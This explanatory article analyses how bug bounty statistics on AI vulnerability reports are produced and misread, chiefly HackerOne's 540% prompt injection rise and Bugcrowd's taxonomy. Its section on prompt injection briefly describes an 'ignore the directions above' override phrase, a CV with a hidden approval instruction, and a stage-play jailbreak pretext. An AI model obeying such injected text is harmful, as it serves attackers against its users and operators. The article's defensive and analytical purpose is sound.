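# How to interpret bug bounty statistics on AI vulnerability reports

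## How a flaw in an AI product becomes a published number

In a bug bounty program, an organization offers to pay outside researchers for reports of security flaws in products it lists. A vulnerability disclosure program accepts the same kind of report but usually pays nothing. An organization can run either kind of program itself or use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts programs for many organizations. A platform can publish totals across the programs it hosts because their reports pass through its systems.

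HackerOne (2025) announced that valid reports of prompt injection, in which someone slips their own instructions to an AI model, had risen by 540% in a year. The increase is equally consistent with AI products becoming more than six times as vulnerable, companies opening more of them to testing, or more researchers trying this attack. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of how a developer's mistake becomes a report that the platform counts.

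The term "AI reports" can mean two different things. An AI vulnerability report describes a flaw in an AI product or feature, however it was found. An AI-assisted report is one that somebody found or wrote with AI tools, and it can concern any kind of product. AI-assisted reports have become much more common. The search software company Elastic used to get 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne. It got over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026), which is three to five times the old annual pace. Elastic attributed the increase to language models making reports almost effortless to write, so the increase is very weak evidence about flaws in AI products.

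### What triage does with a submission

A submission is anything a researcher sends to a program. Triage means checking the submission, reproducing it, rating it and giving it a status. HackerOne sells triage as an add-on to both bounty and disclosure programs, so even on one platform, some customers rely on HackerOne's analysts for the first pass and others do all the triage themselves.

HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes how reports are handled for customers who buy the service. Within about 5 to 15 minutes, an AI system classifies the type of flaw, its severity and the affected asset (the product or component at issue). It then forwards the report to human analysts for validation or leaves it for a human to sort. If its confidence is high enough, it may instead close the report or ask the researcher for more information. For some types of flaw, software also tries to carry out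 the reported attack before a person looks at the report, according to HackerOne's *Agentic validation*. An analyst who finds the report valid writes up the steps to reproduce the flaw, suggests a severity and a reward, and sends the report to the customer.

The customer can still disagree with HackerOne's validation. Under the *HackerOne Process*, the security team's runbook at the software company GitLab, staff review the validation and decide for themselves whether the report is out of scope, informative or a duplicate, or simply describes a feature. They mark it Triaged only after this review.

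A Triaged report on HackerOne is one that awaits a fix, and it becomes Resolved once the fix is in. HackerOne's *Report States* gives four other ways for a report to close:

- **Informative:** the information is valid but requires no action. Programs often use this status for out-of-scope submissions and for known issues they have already listed, and also for risks they have decided to accept.
- **Duplicate:** someone reported the issue earlier, or the customer already knew of it. The status also covers several submissions that a single fix takes care of.
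- **Not Applicable:** the report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no security consequence.
- **Spam:** the report describes no legitimate vulnerability. It may also be incomprehensible, abusive or an advertisement.

A report's outcome affects the researcher's reputation score as well as any payment. Resolved adds 7 points, Informative doesn't change the score, Not Applicable subtracts 5 and Spam subtracts 10. If triage asks for more information and the report stays in that state for more than 30 days, it closes automatically as Informative. The Informative category may therefore include both reports where the researcher couldn't reproduce a chatbot's misbehavior and reports of real problems that the customer chose to accept.

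Bugcrowd splits these cases up differently. The comparison below draws on HackerOne's definitions and on Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a page for customers.

| What triage concluded | Status on HackerOne | Status on Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, fix still to come | Triaged | Unresolved |
| Real flaw, now fixed | Resolved | Resolved |
| Real, but the owner accepts the risk | Informative | Informational |
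| Outside the program's scope | Often Informative | Out of Scope |
| Triage could not reproduce it | Not Applicable, or Informative after the 30 days | Not Reproducible |
| The program already knew | Duplicate | Duplicate, with the status of the original |

Even within Bugcrowd, "valid" needs careful reading, because the pages for customers and researchers describe the same statuses differently. The customer page lists Informational as an accepted status, while *Understanding substates*, the page for researchers, lists it as a rejected status that still counts as valid. Triaged means on the customer page that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed the submission as valid and unique, but on the researcher page that it may be valid and needs another look. A third platform, Intigriti, has its own set of close reasons, and its *Submission states & close reasons* lists out of scope separately from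 informative.

The rule for which reports count as valid can change a total a lot. Suppose a program gets 100 submissions, of which 20 are fixed, 10 await a fix, 15 are real issues whose risk the owner accepts, and 55 are duplicates or rejects. Counting only fixed flaws gives 20 valid reports. Adding those that await a fix gives 30, and adding the accepted risks gives 45. All three totals are defensible, but a platform that switched from the narrowest rule to the widest from one year to the next would show a 125% rise even if the submissions were identical.

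Outsiders can seldom recount the reports themselves. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, once either side requests disclosure, a Resolved report becomes public within 30 days unless one of them objects. This default doesn't apply to reports closed in any other way, so the public sees at most the totals for most reports that triage rejected.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and a conventional flaw

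An application built on a language model typically sends the model one long text containing both the developer's instructions and the material to work on. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In direct injection, the user types this text. In a harmless example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a user of a translation app types a request to ignore the directions above and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!"

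In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads, and the attacker doesn't need access to the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

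A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user might get a picture of blood from an image generator that is meant to refuse such requests by asking for a still from a stage play. Some programs pay for findings like this even though the user hasn't broken into a system or accessed anyone else's data. HackerOne's customer guide, *AI Bug Bounty*, suggests a fixed reward for such safety findings and gives the example of $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood.

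The distinction between a jailbreak and a direct injection is unclear in practice and has changed over time. SC Media reported that the security nonprofit OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 had broadened its description to distinguish direct from indirect injection and to include systems that retrieve documents for the model. Triagers who follow OWASP's wording would have labeled different sets of reports as prompt injection in 2023 and 2025.

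In a conventional flaw such as broken access control, software fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or do something. For example, a customer of an online shop views an order at a web address ending in 1041, changes the ending to 1042, and sees a stranger's order. ACSC, CISA and NSA's *Preventing web application access control abuse*, a joint advisory from Australian and US government agencies, covers this case. The remedy is for the software to check the user's permission on every request that reads, changes or deletes data.

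Such a flaw is comparatively easy to count. The altered address normally works every time, so triage can reproduce it, and a missing check is one mistake with one repair. Prompt injection is harder to count. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and has no built-in division between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and points out that there are endless ways to reword an attack so that it gets past a filter. If ten researchers send ten differently worded prompts that all make the recruiting tool approve a CV, whether they found one flaw or ten depends, under HackerOne's definition of Duplicate, on whether one fix stops them all. The customer may not know that until it has tried.

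### What prevalence means

Prevalence is the share of a defined set of AI products that has a given flaw at a given time, so calculating it requires knowing how many products are in the set. For conventional software, for example, *The 2025 OWASP Top 10* (Doyle, 2025) reports that nearly 4% of tested applications had at least one access control weakness. That figure covers only tested applications, which may be more or less secure than the rest.

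Counts of reports, flaws and attacks are different quantities. Suppose a chatbot has three separate injection flaws, twelve researchers each send in one report about them, and no criminal ever exploits them. That makes twelve reports, three flaws and no attacks, and the chatbot counts once in a calculation of prevalence. If nine more researchers each report the same flaws next month, the number of reports rises to 21 and the other counts stay the same.

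Attack counts can also differ from expert opinion. Practitioners put prompt injection first in the list of risks to language model applications that OWASP (2026) published in August. It would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard against injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That seems plausible, but the incident count would look the same if attackers had so far found easier ways in. Neither explanation shows what share of products have the flaw.

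### From flaw to count

For a flaw to show up in a published count of AI vulnerability reports, it first has to exist. The product and the type of flaw have to be in a program's scope. A researcher has to look for the flaw, find it and decide to report it. Triage has to reproduce it and accept it as new, and finally a person or a piece of software has to label the report as AI. If $N$ is the number of flaws and $C$ the published count, the expected count is

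$$E[C] = N \cdot p_{\text{scope}} \cdot p_{\text{look}} \cdot p_{\text{find}} \cdot p_{\text{report}} \cdot p_{\text{reproduce}} \cdot p_{\text{new}} \cdot p_{\text{label}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that step for a flaw that has already passed all the earlier ones. Flaws need not be equally easy to find for this to hold, nor independent of each other, because each $p$ is an average over the flaws that got that far. An average can shift simply because the mix does. If companies add a batch of badly built chatbots to their programs, $p_{\text{find}}$ goes up without any researcher becoming more skilled.

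At least one of these factors has certainly changed. Programs exclude many kinds of model behavior, but the number of HackerOne customer programs with AI in scope rose 270% in 2025, to 1,121. The last factor is easier to overlook. HackerOne lets customers register a language model or a link to one as an "AI Model" asset, which is one way to identify AI reports. If a customer lists its chatbot only as part of its website, a count by asset type would miss a valid injection report about the chatbot. A count by type of flaw would include that report if the person triaging it chose the right type.

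Acceptance rates can't fill in the middle of the chain because they cover all reports, including those that describe no flaw. Elastic rejects roughly 70% of reports at its analysis stage, and many of those presumably describe no flaw. The chance that a report of a real flaw survives that stage should therefore be higher than 30%.

The formula also simplifies by counting each flaw at most once and leaving out reports that triage accepts by mistake. If a platform includes duplicates in its total, one has to multiply the result by the average number of counted reports per flaw.

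As an invented example, suppose there are 4,000 AI products and 1,600 of them have at least one prompt injection flaw, so prevalence is 1,600 / 4,000 = 40%. Those 1,600 products have 2,000 such flaws between them. These numbers stay the same for two years, but in the second year companies double the share of flaws that fall within scope, and researchers look for a larger share of those.

| Step | Probability, year 1 | Flaws left | Probability, year 2 | Flaws left |
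|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | – | 2,000 | – | 2,000 |
| In scope | 0.20 | 400 | **0.40** | 800 |
| Looked for | 0.40 | 160 | **0.60** | 480 |
| Found | 0.50 | 80 | 0.50 | 240 |
| Reported | 0.75 | 60 | 0.75 | 180 |
| Reproduced | 0.80 | 48 | 0.80 | 144 |
| Accepted as new | 0.75 | 36 | 0.75 | 108 |
| Labeled as AI | 0.75 | 27 | 0.75 | 81 |

The expected count goes from 27 to 81. One probability doubled and another rose by half, and 2 × 1.5 = 3. A press release could truthfully announce a 200% rise in valid prompt injection reports in a year when prevalence stood still at 40%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a jump of this size: if flaws made it through independently of each other, a count of 27 would typically vary by about 5 either way. (Real counts probably vary more, since one new trick can work on many products at once.)

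The expected count would still have risen by half, from 27 to about 40, even if developers had removed half of the flaws before the second year began. But a wider scope doesn't guarantee more reports. If the same researchers had spread the same hours over twice as many flaws, $p_{\text{look}}$ might have dropped from 0.40 to 0.20, and the count would have stayed at 27.

Estimating the number of flaws from the count requires dividing the count by the product of all seven probabilities, which in the second year is 81 / 2,000, or about 4%. Someone outside the platform would have to guess that product. If they guess that between 2% and 8% of flaws end up in the count, 81 reports could come from anywhere between about 1,000 and 4,000 flaws. Estimating prevalence would also require knowing how many products there are and how the flaws are spread among them.

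## Establishing what HackerOne's AI figures count

HackerOne's 540% figure comes from the ninth edition of its annual *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which draws on platform data and surveys and covers July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025. Valid AI reports of all types rose 210% over the previous year, and rewards for them rose 339%. Total valid reports rose only 7%, to 84,900, so the share concerning AI nearly tripled (3.10 / 1.07 = 2.9).

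Growth was very uneven across the categories HackerOne used to sort AI reports, which were the ten risks on an OWASP list. Five categories grew by 36% or less, and one shrank by 5%. Reports of AI products disclosing sensitive information grew 152%. Prompt injection grew fastest, and its share of all AI reports roughly doubled (6.40 / 3.10 = 2.06). Its share the year before can't have been more than about 48%, or it would now exceed 100%.

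HackerOne also divides AI reports into security and safety issues. Its examples of security issues are prompt injection, model manipulation and exposed endpoints. Safety issues include ethical misuse and problems with the integrity of a model's output. An exposed endpoint is an address where software accepts requests from people who shouldn't be able to reach it. This is a conventional flaw even when the software is connected to a model, so the AI total mixes model behavior with ordinary software mistakes.

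According to HackerOne, security issues made up 65% of the 210% increase, and safety issues 35%. This is a split of the additional reports, and the split of the whole year's reports is different. In the previous edition, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), safety issues were 55% of AI vulnerability reports. Suppose that there were 100 AI reports in the base year, 55 on safety and 45 on security. The increase then adds about 74 on safety and 136 on security, for totals of 129 and 181. Safety would have gone from 55% of AI reports to about 41%, even though the number of safety reports more than doubled. (The 55% refers to reports submitted, which may include some that triage rejected, so this is only a rough reconstruction.)

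### What the methodology notes leave out

In the notes at the end of the 2025 edition, HackerOne gives the dates the data cover and says that the data are aggregated and anonymized, that they come from all customer programs active in that period, and that the totals include only validated vulnerabilities. HackerOne doesn't give the number of valid AI reports for either year, in the notes or the main text. A 210% rise could be from 1,000 reports to 3,100, or from 10 to 31, in which case a single researcher with one good technique could have produced the whole increase in a month.

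HackerOne also doesn't explain in the notes whether it identified AI reports by type of asset, type of flaw or both, or whether one report can fall under several OWASP categories. It doesn't specify whether the AI count includes findings from AI red teaming, a service in which a customer invites researchers to attack an AI product for a limited time. If it does, a few large projects could add a lot of reports without any change in the standing bounty programs.

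HackerOne has no report status named "valid", so the meaning of "validated" is also partly a guess. In material for the next edition, HackerOne (2026) describes a growing backlog of valid but unresolved findings, so "valid" must include reports awaiting a fix as well as those already fixed. It is still unclear whether Informative reports count. This could matter a lot for AI products, because a company that can't fully fix prompt injection will presumably accept the risk in some cases and close the report as Informative.

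The way reports are labeled can also change from year to year. In the 2025 edition, valid reports of improper authorization fell 9%, while reports of improper access control, a closely related flaw, rose 18%. HackerOne attributes this to researchers and triage teams classifying such flaws more precisely, rather than to progress on authorization. Something similar may have happened with prompt injection, which was a newer and less familiar label in the base year. If triagers filed some early injection reports under another label, part of the 540% increase would come from relabeling. HackerOne has published nothing that shows how large that part is.

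### Converting the growth into rates

The obvious way to correct for wider testing is to divide the growth in reports by the growth in programs. HackerOne put the number of programs at 1,121, up 270%, out of more than 1,950 customer programs. A 270% rise means 3.70 times as many programs, so this correction divides each of the other growth factors by 3.70.

| Quantity | Published change | Growth factor | Factor per program | Change per program |
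|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | +210% | 3.10 | 0.84 | −16% |
| Valid prompt injection reports | +540% | 6.40 | 1.73 | +73% |
| Rewards for valid AI reports | +339% | 4.39 | 1.19 | +19% |

The number of AI reports tripled, but the average program in HackerOne's count received 16% fewer of them. Prompt injection reports per program rose 73%, a substantial increase but far below 540%. Rewards grew faster than reports, so the average reward per valid AI report rose by about 42% (4.39 / 3.10 = 1.42). Higher rewards may have attracted more reports, since HackerOne found that valid reports tend to drop after programs cut their bounties.

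The program count is a poor denominator because it depends on the numerator. HackerOne defines the 1,121 as programs "with AI in Scope or with a Valid AI Report", so a program that never listed an AI product is counted once it receives one valid AI report.

To see how much this can distort the rate, suppose 300 programs with AI in scope receive 900 valid AI reports in a year. The next year, they again receive 900, but researchers also start testing chatbots on the websites of 800 other companies, whose scopes list the sites only as websites, not as AI assets. Each of those companies gets one valid AI report. The number of programs rises from 300 to 1,100 and the number of reports from 900 to 1,700, so reports per program fall from 3.0 to about 1.5, even though no program received fewer reports and no company changed its scope.

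In its press release, HackerOne left out the second half of the definition and described all 1,121 programs as having included AI in scope. Jessica Williams, a contributor to the 2025 edition, kept both halves in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, her summary of it for the company's blog. The longer version is the one to use. Under it, some unknown part of the 270% is just another way of counting the rise in AI reports.

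HackerOne also doesn't say how long a program must have AI in scope to count, so a company that listed its chatbot in June 2025 presumably counts as much as one that had it listed all year. The published figures imply 1,121 / 3.70 = 303 programs in the base year and, if none dropped out, 818 new ones. If the new programs joined evenly over the year, they were open to AI testing for an average of six months. Total exposure would then be 303 + 818 / 2 = 712 program-years, where a program-year is one program open to AI testing for one year.

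Whether the rate of valid AI reports per program-year fell depends on how long the 303 programs in the base year were open. If all of them were open for the full year, exposure grew by a factor of 2.35 and the rate rose 32%. But many of the 303 were probably also new. HackerOne reported in its 2024 edition that the number of AI assets in its programs had grown 171%. If the number of programs grew at the same pace, the base year had only about 207 program-years, and the rate fell 10%. Prompt injection reports per program-year rose in both cases, by 172% in the first and 86% in the second.

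The 16% drop is too fragile to show that AI products became safer, or even that the typical program received fewer AI reports. The rise in prompt injection reports per program is more robust because it appears under each of these ways of counting exposure, though it could still come from relabeling or from researchers concentrating on this kind of attack.

### Why the 2026 edition does not continue the series

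The tenth edition, which HackerOne renamed the Security Research Report, covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties. On its page for the edition, HackerOne reports that valid AI vulnerability reports grew 222% in two years. The page has no growth figure for prompt injection that would directly update the earlier 540%.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview that the number of programs with AI assets in scope had doubled over the same two years (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Since reports rose 3.22-fold, reports per program rose by 61% (3.22 / 2 = 1.61), or about 27% a year. "Doubled" is a round figure. If the true factor was between 1.8 and 2.2, the rise was between 46% and 79%.

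This denominator is better than the one from 2025 because it counts only programs that list an AI asset. However, the numerator may still include AI reports sent to programs that list none. The bigger problem is that the result is hard to reconcile with the previous edition, in which reports per program fell.

The two editions should overlap. If the two-year figures start from the year that ended in June 2024, they include the rapid growth that the 2025 edition describes. Dividing the two-year growth factor by the first year's factor then gives the second year's growth factor.

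| Quantity | First year, from the 2025 edition | Both years, from the 2026 figures | Implied second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | × 3.10 | × 3.22 | × 1.04 |
| Programs with AI | × 3.70 | × 2.0 | × 0.54 |
| All valid reports | × 1.07 | × 1.16 | × 1.09 |

The last row, which combines the published totals with the 7% growth, looks reasonable, but the others don't. They imply that AI reports grew by just 4% in the latest year, more slowly than reports of all kinds, after tripling the year before. They also imply that the number of programs fell by 46%, from 1,121 to about 606. Growth in AI reports could have halted suddenly, but it is very hard to believe that nearly half of these customers withdrew their AI products from testing while HackerOne was describing AI as a growing part of its business. At least one of the measures must have changed between editions.

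A difference in how programs were defined is an obvious possible explanation, since Sprague spoke only of programs with AI assets in scope. At most 303 programs had AI in scope in the base year, so after doubling there were at most 606 in the latest year. If no more than 606 had AI in scope in the year between, this explanation requires that at least 515 of the 1,121 programs (46%) entered the 2025 count only because they received a valid AI report. This is possible, because many companies have a chatbot somewhere on a website that they list as a single asset. But it would mean that close to half or more of the supposed expansion in AI testing consisted of researchers finding AI flaws in places that nobody had listed as AI.

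A new definition of a program wouldn't explain the 4%, because that figure doesn't involve programs. HackerOne may have revised the number of AI reports in the base year. If AI reports really grew by 50% in the latest year, the two-year factor measured from the original base would be 3.10 × 1.5 = 4.65. To get 3.22, HackerOne would have to have raised the base by 44%, for example by reclassifying some old reports as AI reports.

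Two figures that don't concern AI suggest that HackerOne doesn't always calculate growth from the number it published the year before. In the 2024 edition, it gave the average bounty as $1,116. In the 2025 edition, it gave the average as $1,090 and presented this as a 4% increase, which implies a base of about $1,048. Compared with the $1,116 published a year earlier, the average had fallen by 2%. The base for all valid reports changed less, from a published 78,042 to an implied 79,300 or so.

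The periods may differ too. HackerOne said in its announcement of the 2024 edition that it compiled the report between June 2023 and August 2024. If the data cover those 15 months, using them as the base for the 2026 comparison would inflate the base by about a quarter and hide real growth of roughly 30% in the latest year.

The categories changed as well. In 2025 HackerOne used an older OWASP list, with headings such as "insecure output handling" and "overreliance". The 2026 page has "improper output handling" (up 264% in two years), "misinformation" (up 455%) and "system prompt leakage" (up 557%), in which a chatbot reveals the hidden instructions its developer gave it. These names match the list OWASP released in November 2024. The older list had no separate category for system prompt leakage, and the base year had probably ended before the new list came out. To calculate a two-year rise,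 HackerOne must have somehow assigned older reports to the new category. If it relabeled them by hand or with software, it could easily have changed the total number of AI reports.

HackerOne hasn't published enough to choose among these explanations, and several could be true together. Until it does, each growth figure can be used only with other figures from the same edition. A number calculated across editions, such as a slowdown in AI report growth to 4%, may reflect only a change in how HackerOne counts reports. HackerOne could settle the question by publishing the AI count for each of the three years under one definition.

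### Estimating how many AI reports there were

Payouts give a rough idea of the missing count. Knowles (2025) reported in *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* that programs on HackerOne paid more than $2.1 million for AI vulnerabilities in the year covered by the 2025 edition. Dividing this sum by the average reward would give the number of paid reports.

In its 2024 edition, HackerOne put the average reward at $401 for AI safety reports and $689 for what it called AI security programs. These averages are a year too old, but total AI rewards grew by a factor of 4.39 over the next year and valid AI reports by a factor of 3.10, so the average reward should have grown by a factor of 1.42. The table applies this factor to the safety average, the security average and a mixture of 55% safety and 45% security, the split in the 2024 edition.

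| Average reward in 2024 | Scaled to 2025 | Paid AI reports in 2025 | Share of 84,900 valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $401 (safety only) | $568 | about 3,700 | 4.4% |
| $531 (mixture) | $751 | about 2,800 | 3.3% |
| $689 (security only) | $976 | about 2,200 | 2.5% |

The mixture seems like the best guess, since both kinds of report certainly existed. It implies about 900 paid AI reports in the base year, which is too many for chance to be a serious explanation for a tripling.

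This estimate makes several assumptions that could be wrong:

- The 2024 averages have to apply to the base year of the 2025 edition, although the two periods may not match.
- The $689 has to be an average per report. HackerOne's wording leaves open that it averaged over programs.
- The share of valid AI reports that earned a reward has to be the same in both years.
- Every valid AI report has to have earned a reward if the last column is to be the share of AI among valid reports.

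The last assumption is surely false, because vulnerability disclosure programs usually pay nothing. Across the platform, $81 million in payouts at an average bounty of $1,090 is about 74,300 bounties for 84,900 valid reports. So about one valid report in eight went unpaid, and probably somewhat more, since the $81 million includes bonuses. If AI reports went unpaid equally often, the middle estimate rises from 2,800 to 3,200 valid AI reports, or 3.8% of the total, and the upper estimate to about 5%.

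The 2025 edition also allows a check that doesn't use the 2024 averages. Programs paid $8.4 million for 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. That is $635 per report, compared with an average of $954 across all valid reports. At the cross-site scripting average, $2.1 million would pay for about 3,300 AI reports, and at the overall average it would pay for 2,200. Both numbers are within the range above. This isn't strong confirmation, because AI reports could earn much more or less than either average, but they would have to average less than $250 each to make up a tenth of all valid reports.

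Cross-site scripting reports thus outnumbered AI reports by something like four to one in the year when HackerOne announced the surge, and the plausible range of paid AI reports allows a ratio from 3.6 to 6. A single conventional type of flaw accounted for 15.5% of valid reports, and all types of AI flaw together for perhaps 3% or 4%. (The categories can overlap, since a chatbot's output can carry a script into a user's browser.)

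Percentages also make the AI increase look larger relative to other increases than it was. Valid AI reports rose by 210%, or perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 reports. Reports of insecure direct object references, the type of flaw in the earlier online shop example, rose by 29% from a base of about 4,660, or about 1,350 reports. The two increases therefore added roughly comparable numbers of reports to triage and fix.

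AI reports did, however, contribute a lot to the platform's growth. Valid reports of all kinds increased by about 5,550, after subtracting declines in categories such as cross-site scripting. An increase of 1,500 to 2,500 AI reports equals 27% to 45% of that net increase. A category that makes up a small share of all reports can therefore still add a lot to next year's workload.

### How the figures change in retelling

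A common error is to apply a percentage to the wrong group. TechRadar's *Rising AI threats are making firms turn back to human intelligence* stated that 55% of all reported vulnerabilities were AI safety issues. HackerOne's figure was that safety issues made up 55% of AI vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024) correctly reported.

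There were 78,042 valid reports in the 2024 edition, and 55% of them would be about 42,900 AI safety reports. By the estimate above, there were only some hundreds, so TechRadar's version is probably too high by a factor of more than 60. The article also names cross-site scripting as the top vulnerability in bug bounty programs, which would be impossible if AI safety issues made up more than half of the reports.

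The 65% from the 2025 edition was also misread, though less seriously. In Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025), Diana Kelley, the security chief of the AI security company Noma Security, took it as the share of AI vulnerabilities that concern prompt injection, exposed endpoints and similar issues, whereas HackerOne had described their share of the increase. Under the reconstruction above, their share of the total would be about 59%, so the error makes little practical difference.

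Kelley also read the 210% as confirmation of how fast the threat was evolving, and cited as support the 78% of HackerOne customers whose concern about AI had grown. The survey behind the 78% had 99 respondents. Another HackerOne page, *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025), gives the figure as 72%, "up from 48% in 2024". But the 48% was the share of a panel of 500 security leaders who named generative AI among their most significant risks. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show a rise from 48% to either 72% or 78%. Reading about a surge in AI reports may also make customers more worried, so their concern is weak evidence that the surge reflects a growing threat.

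Other retellings change what was counted. HackerOne's notes and charts refer to valid reports of prompt injection, but in its press release HackerOne described a 540% surge in prompt injection "vulnerabilities". SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reported that prompt injection flaws surged by 540%, and Knowles reported that prompt injection attacks rose by that amount. Each step makes the claim stronger, but HackerOne's platform data can establish only that reports rose.

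The program count has also been restated in misleading ways. The 2025 edition reports 1,121 programs, old and new together, a rise of 270%. HackerOne's press release called this a rise in "AI program adoption", which a reader could easily take to mean companies adopting AI. Knowles wrote that customers had included 1,121 new AI assets, 73% more than in the prior year. One program can list many AI assets, so a reports-per-asset figure computed from Knowles's version would be meaningless.

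AI rewards accounted for about 17% of the increase in HackerOne's payouts, although Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, attributed the sharp increase to the rapid development of AI-related vulnerabilities. Total payouts rose 13%, or about $9.3 million, to $81 million. AI rewards rose by $1.6 million, from about $0.5 million to $2.1 million.

The confusion between reports about AI and reports made with AI is harder to spot, partly because HackerOne puts the two close together. The 2025 edition is subtitled "The Rise of the Bionic Hacker", and a "bionic hacker" is HackerOne's name for a researcher who uses AI tools. The 210% figure appears on the opening page in a passage about these researchers, so a hurried reader could think that AI-assisted reports had tripled. In the interview with Sprague, the phrase "AI vulnerability reports" links to an article that, judging by its web address,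 is about vulnerabilities that Google's AI discovered.

HackerOne counts human reports on AI assets separately from AI-generated reports. Jewel Timpe, its director of triage, drew this distinction in a webinar that the company summarized in *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*. The 2025 edition has separate figures for "hackbots", autonomous programs that look for flaws and submit reports. They made over 1,100 submissions, of which more than 560 were valid. According to Williams, 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting, a decades-old kind of web flaw. Adding all 560 to the estimated 2,800 paid AI reports would inflate that count by 20%, mostly with reports unrelated to flaws in AI products.

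## Comparing figures from Bugcrowd and vendors' own programs

Bugcrowd's and Google's figures can't directly confirm or contradict HackerOne's 540%. An industry-wide surge in reports about AI products should show up in other programs' figures too, but Bugcrowd and vendors such as Google publish different quantities from HackerOne. Bugcrowd has a detailed public list of AI flaw types, but its headline statistics concern other flaws. Google mostly publishes the amounts it pays.

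### How Bugcrowd classifies AI flaws

Bugcrowd sorts flaws using its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), a public list of flaw types that it revises several times a year. Most types have a default priority from P1, the most severe, to P5. For the rest, the priority varies by case.

Bugcrowd (2023) announced that version 1.12 of its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* was the first to define flaws in large language models. The taxonomy's changelog dates this version December 18, 2023. It added a category called "AI Application Security" with four entries, which Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* describes.

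| Entry | Default priority | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P1 | Manipulating the prompt so that the model behaves maliciously, including through jailbreaks |
| Output handling | P1 | Other software accepting the model's output unconditionally, which can allow cross-site scripting |
| Training data poisoning | P1 | Corrupting what the model learns |
| Excessive agency | P2 | A model having more functions, permissions or autonomy than intended, which an attacker can use |

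These entries overlap with OWASP's list, which HackerOne also used, but the two platforms' AI categories still differ. A count of Bugcrowd's AI category would miss data leaks from language models, which Bugcrowd expected to become common but left in "Disclosure of Secrets", an older category that isn't specific to AI. It would also miss prompts that crash an application, which Bugcrowd put under denial of service.

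If a support chatbot reads a malicious email and sends the attacker another customer's address, a Bugcrowd triager could reasonably label the report as prompt injection, excessive agency or disclosure of secrets. The last label is outside Bugcrowd's AI category, so if triagers choose it for 30 out of 100 such reports, the AI category contains only 70. HackerOne has an AI category for disclosing sensitive information, so it could count all of the same 100 reports, or 43% more.

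Jailbreaks cause a similar problem. Bugcrowd's definition of prompt injection includes getting a model to misbehave through role-play, while HackerOne's guide for customers classifies a forbidden image as a safety finding. A rise in jailbreak reports could therefore raise Bugcrowd's prompt injection count without changing HackerOne's.

Version 1.14, released on July 9, 2024, expanded the list again with eight entries for bias. One, representation bias, applies when the training data omit or underrepresent groups that the model is meant to serve. Bugcrowd presented the additions as a way to reduce discrimination and other social harm. The bias entries are in five new categories outside "AI Application Security", so anyone totaling AI flaws has to decide whether to include them. If a platform received 200 reports in the AI category in each of two years, and 50 bias reports only in the second,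 including the bias reports would make the total rise by 25%.

Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* describes version 1.17 (August 2025) as an expansion for cloud security and version 1.18 (March 2026) as a change to how the list connects to severity scores. Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.19.1)*, from July 2026, describes additions for server settings and Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. None of these notes mentions AI. Version 1.16, released between March and August 2025, is also worth checking when comparing AI categories from before and after mid-2025.

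### Why a new category seems to grow from nothing

Before version 1.12, triagers had to put prompt injection reports in some other category or leave them unclassified. A count by category would therefore show no prompt injection reports for most of 2023, even if researchers had submitted many. Percentage growth over 2023 is undefined if that year's count is zero, and can be enormous if the count covers only a few days.

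Suppose Bugcrowd customers received 20 prompt injection reports every month in 2023 and 2024. The category existed for only the last 14 days of 2023, so with perfect labeling it would have contained about 9 reports that year and 240 the next. That would be a rise of about 2,500%, even though customers received the same number of reports in both years.

Triagers would probably miss some eligible reports at first, which would spread the growth over several years. If there were 240 eligible reports each year, and triagers used the new label for half of them in 2024 and 90% in 2025, the count would rise from 120 to 216, another 80% of growth.

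A new category can also lead researchers to submit more reports. Bugcrowd said that the AI entries would help hackers look for specific flaws and help program owners design scope and rewards. Prompt injection's default priority of P1, for example, gives researchers a good reason to look for it. The additional reports are real, but the flaws may have existed before the category was added.

The best correction is to relabel the old reports under the new definitions and republish both years. If that isn't possible, an analyst can start the series with the category's first full year and treat growth over the next year or two cautiously. Counting by product avoids this problem, because a report about a chatbot is counted under that chatbot whatever the flaw is called.

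### What Bugcrowd's annual reports measure

Bugcrowd's 2025 report for chief information security officers draws on hundreds of thousands of data points from bounty and disclosure programs. The main results, as listed in Digital IT News' *Bugcrowd Inside the Mind of a CISO 2025 Report*, don't include a count or growth rate for AI vulnerability reports. Hardware vulnerabilities rose 88%, network vulnerabilities doubled, and critical cases of broken access control rose 36%.

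Critical vulnerabilities that expose sensitive data rose 42%. Some of these could be AI flaws, since the VRT groups leaks from language models with other leaks of secrets. But they could equally come from ordinary databases, and the percentage doesn't show which.

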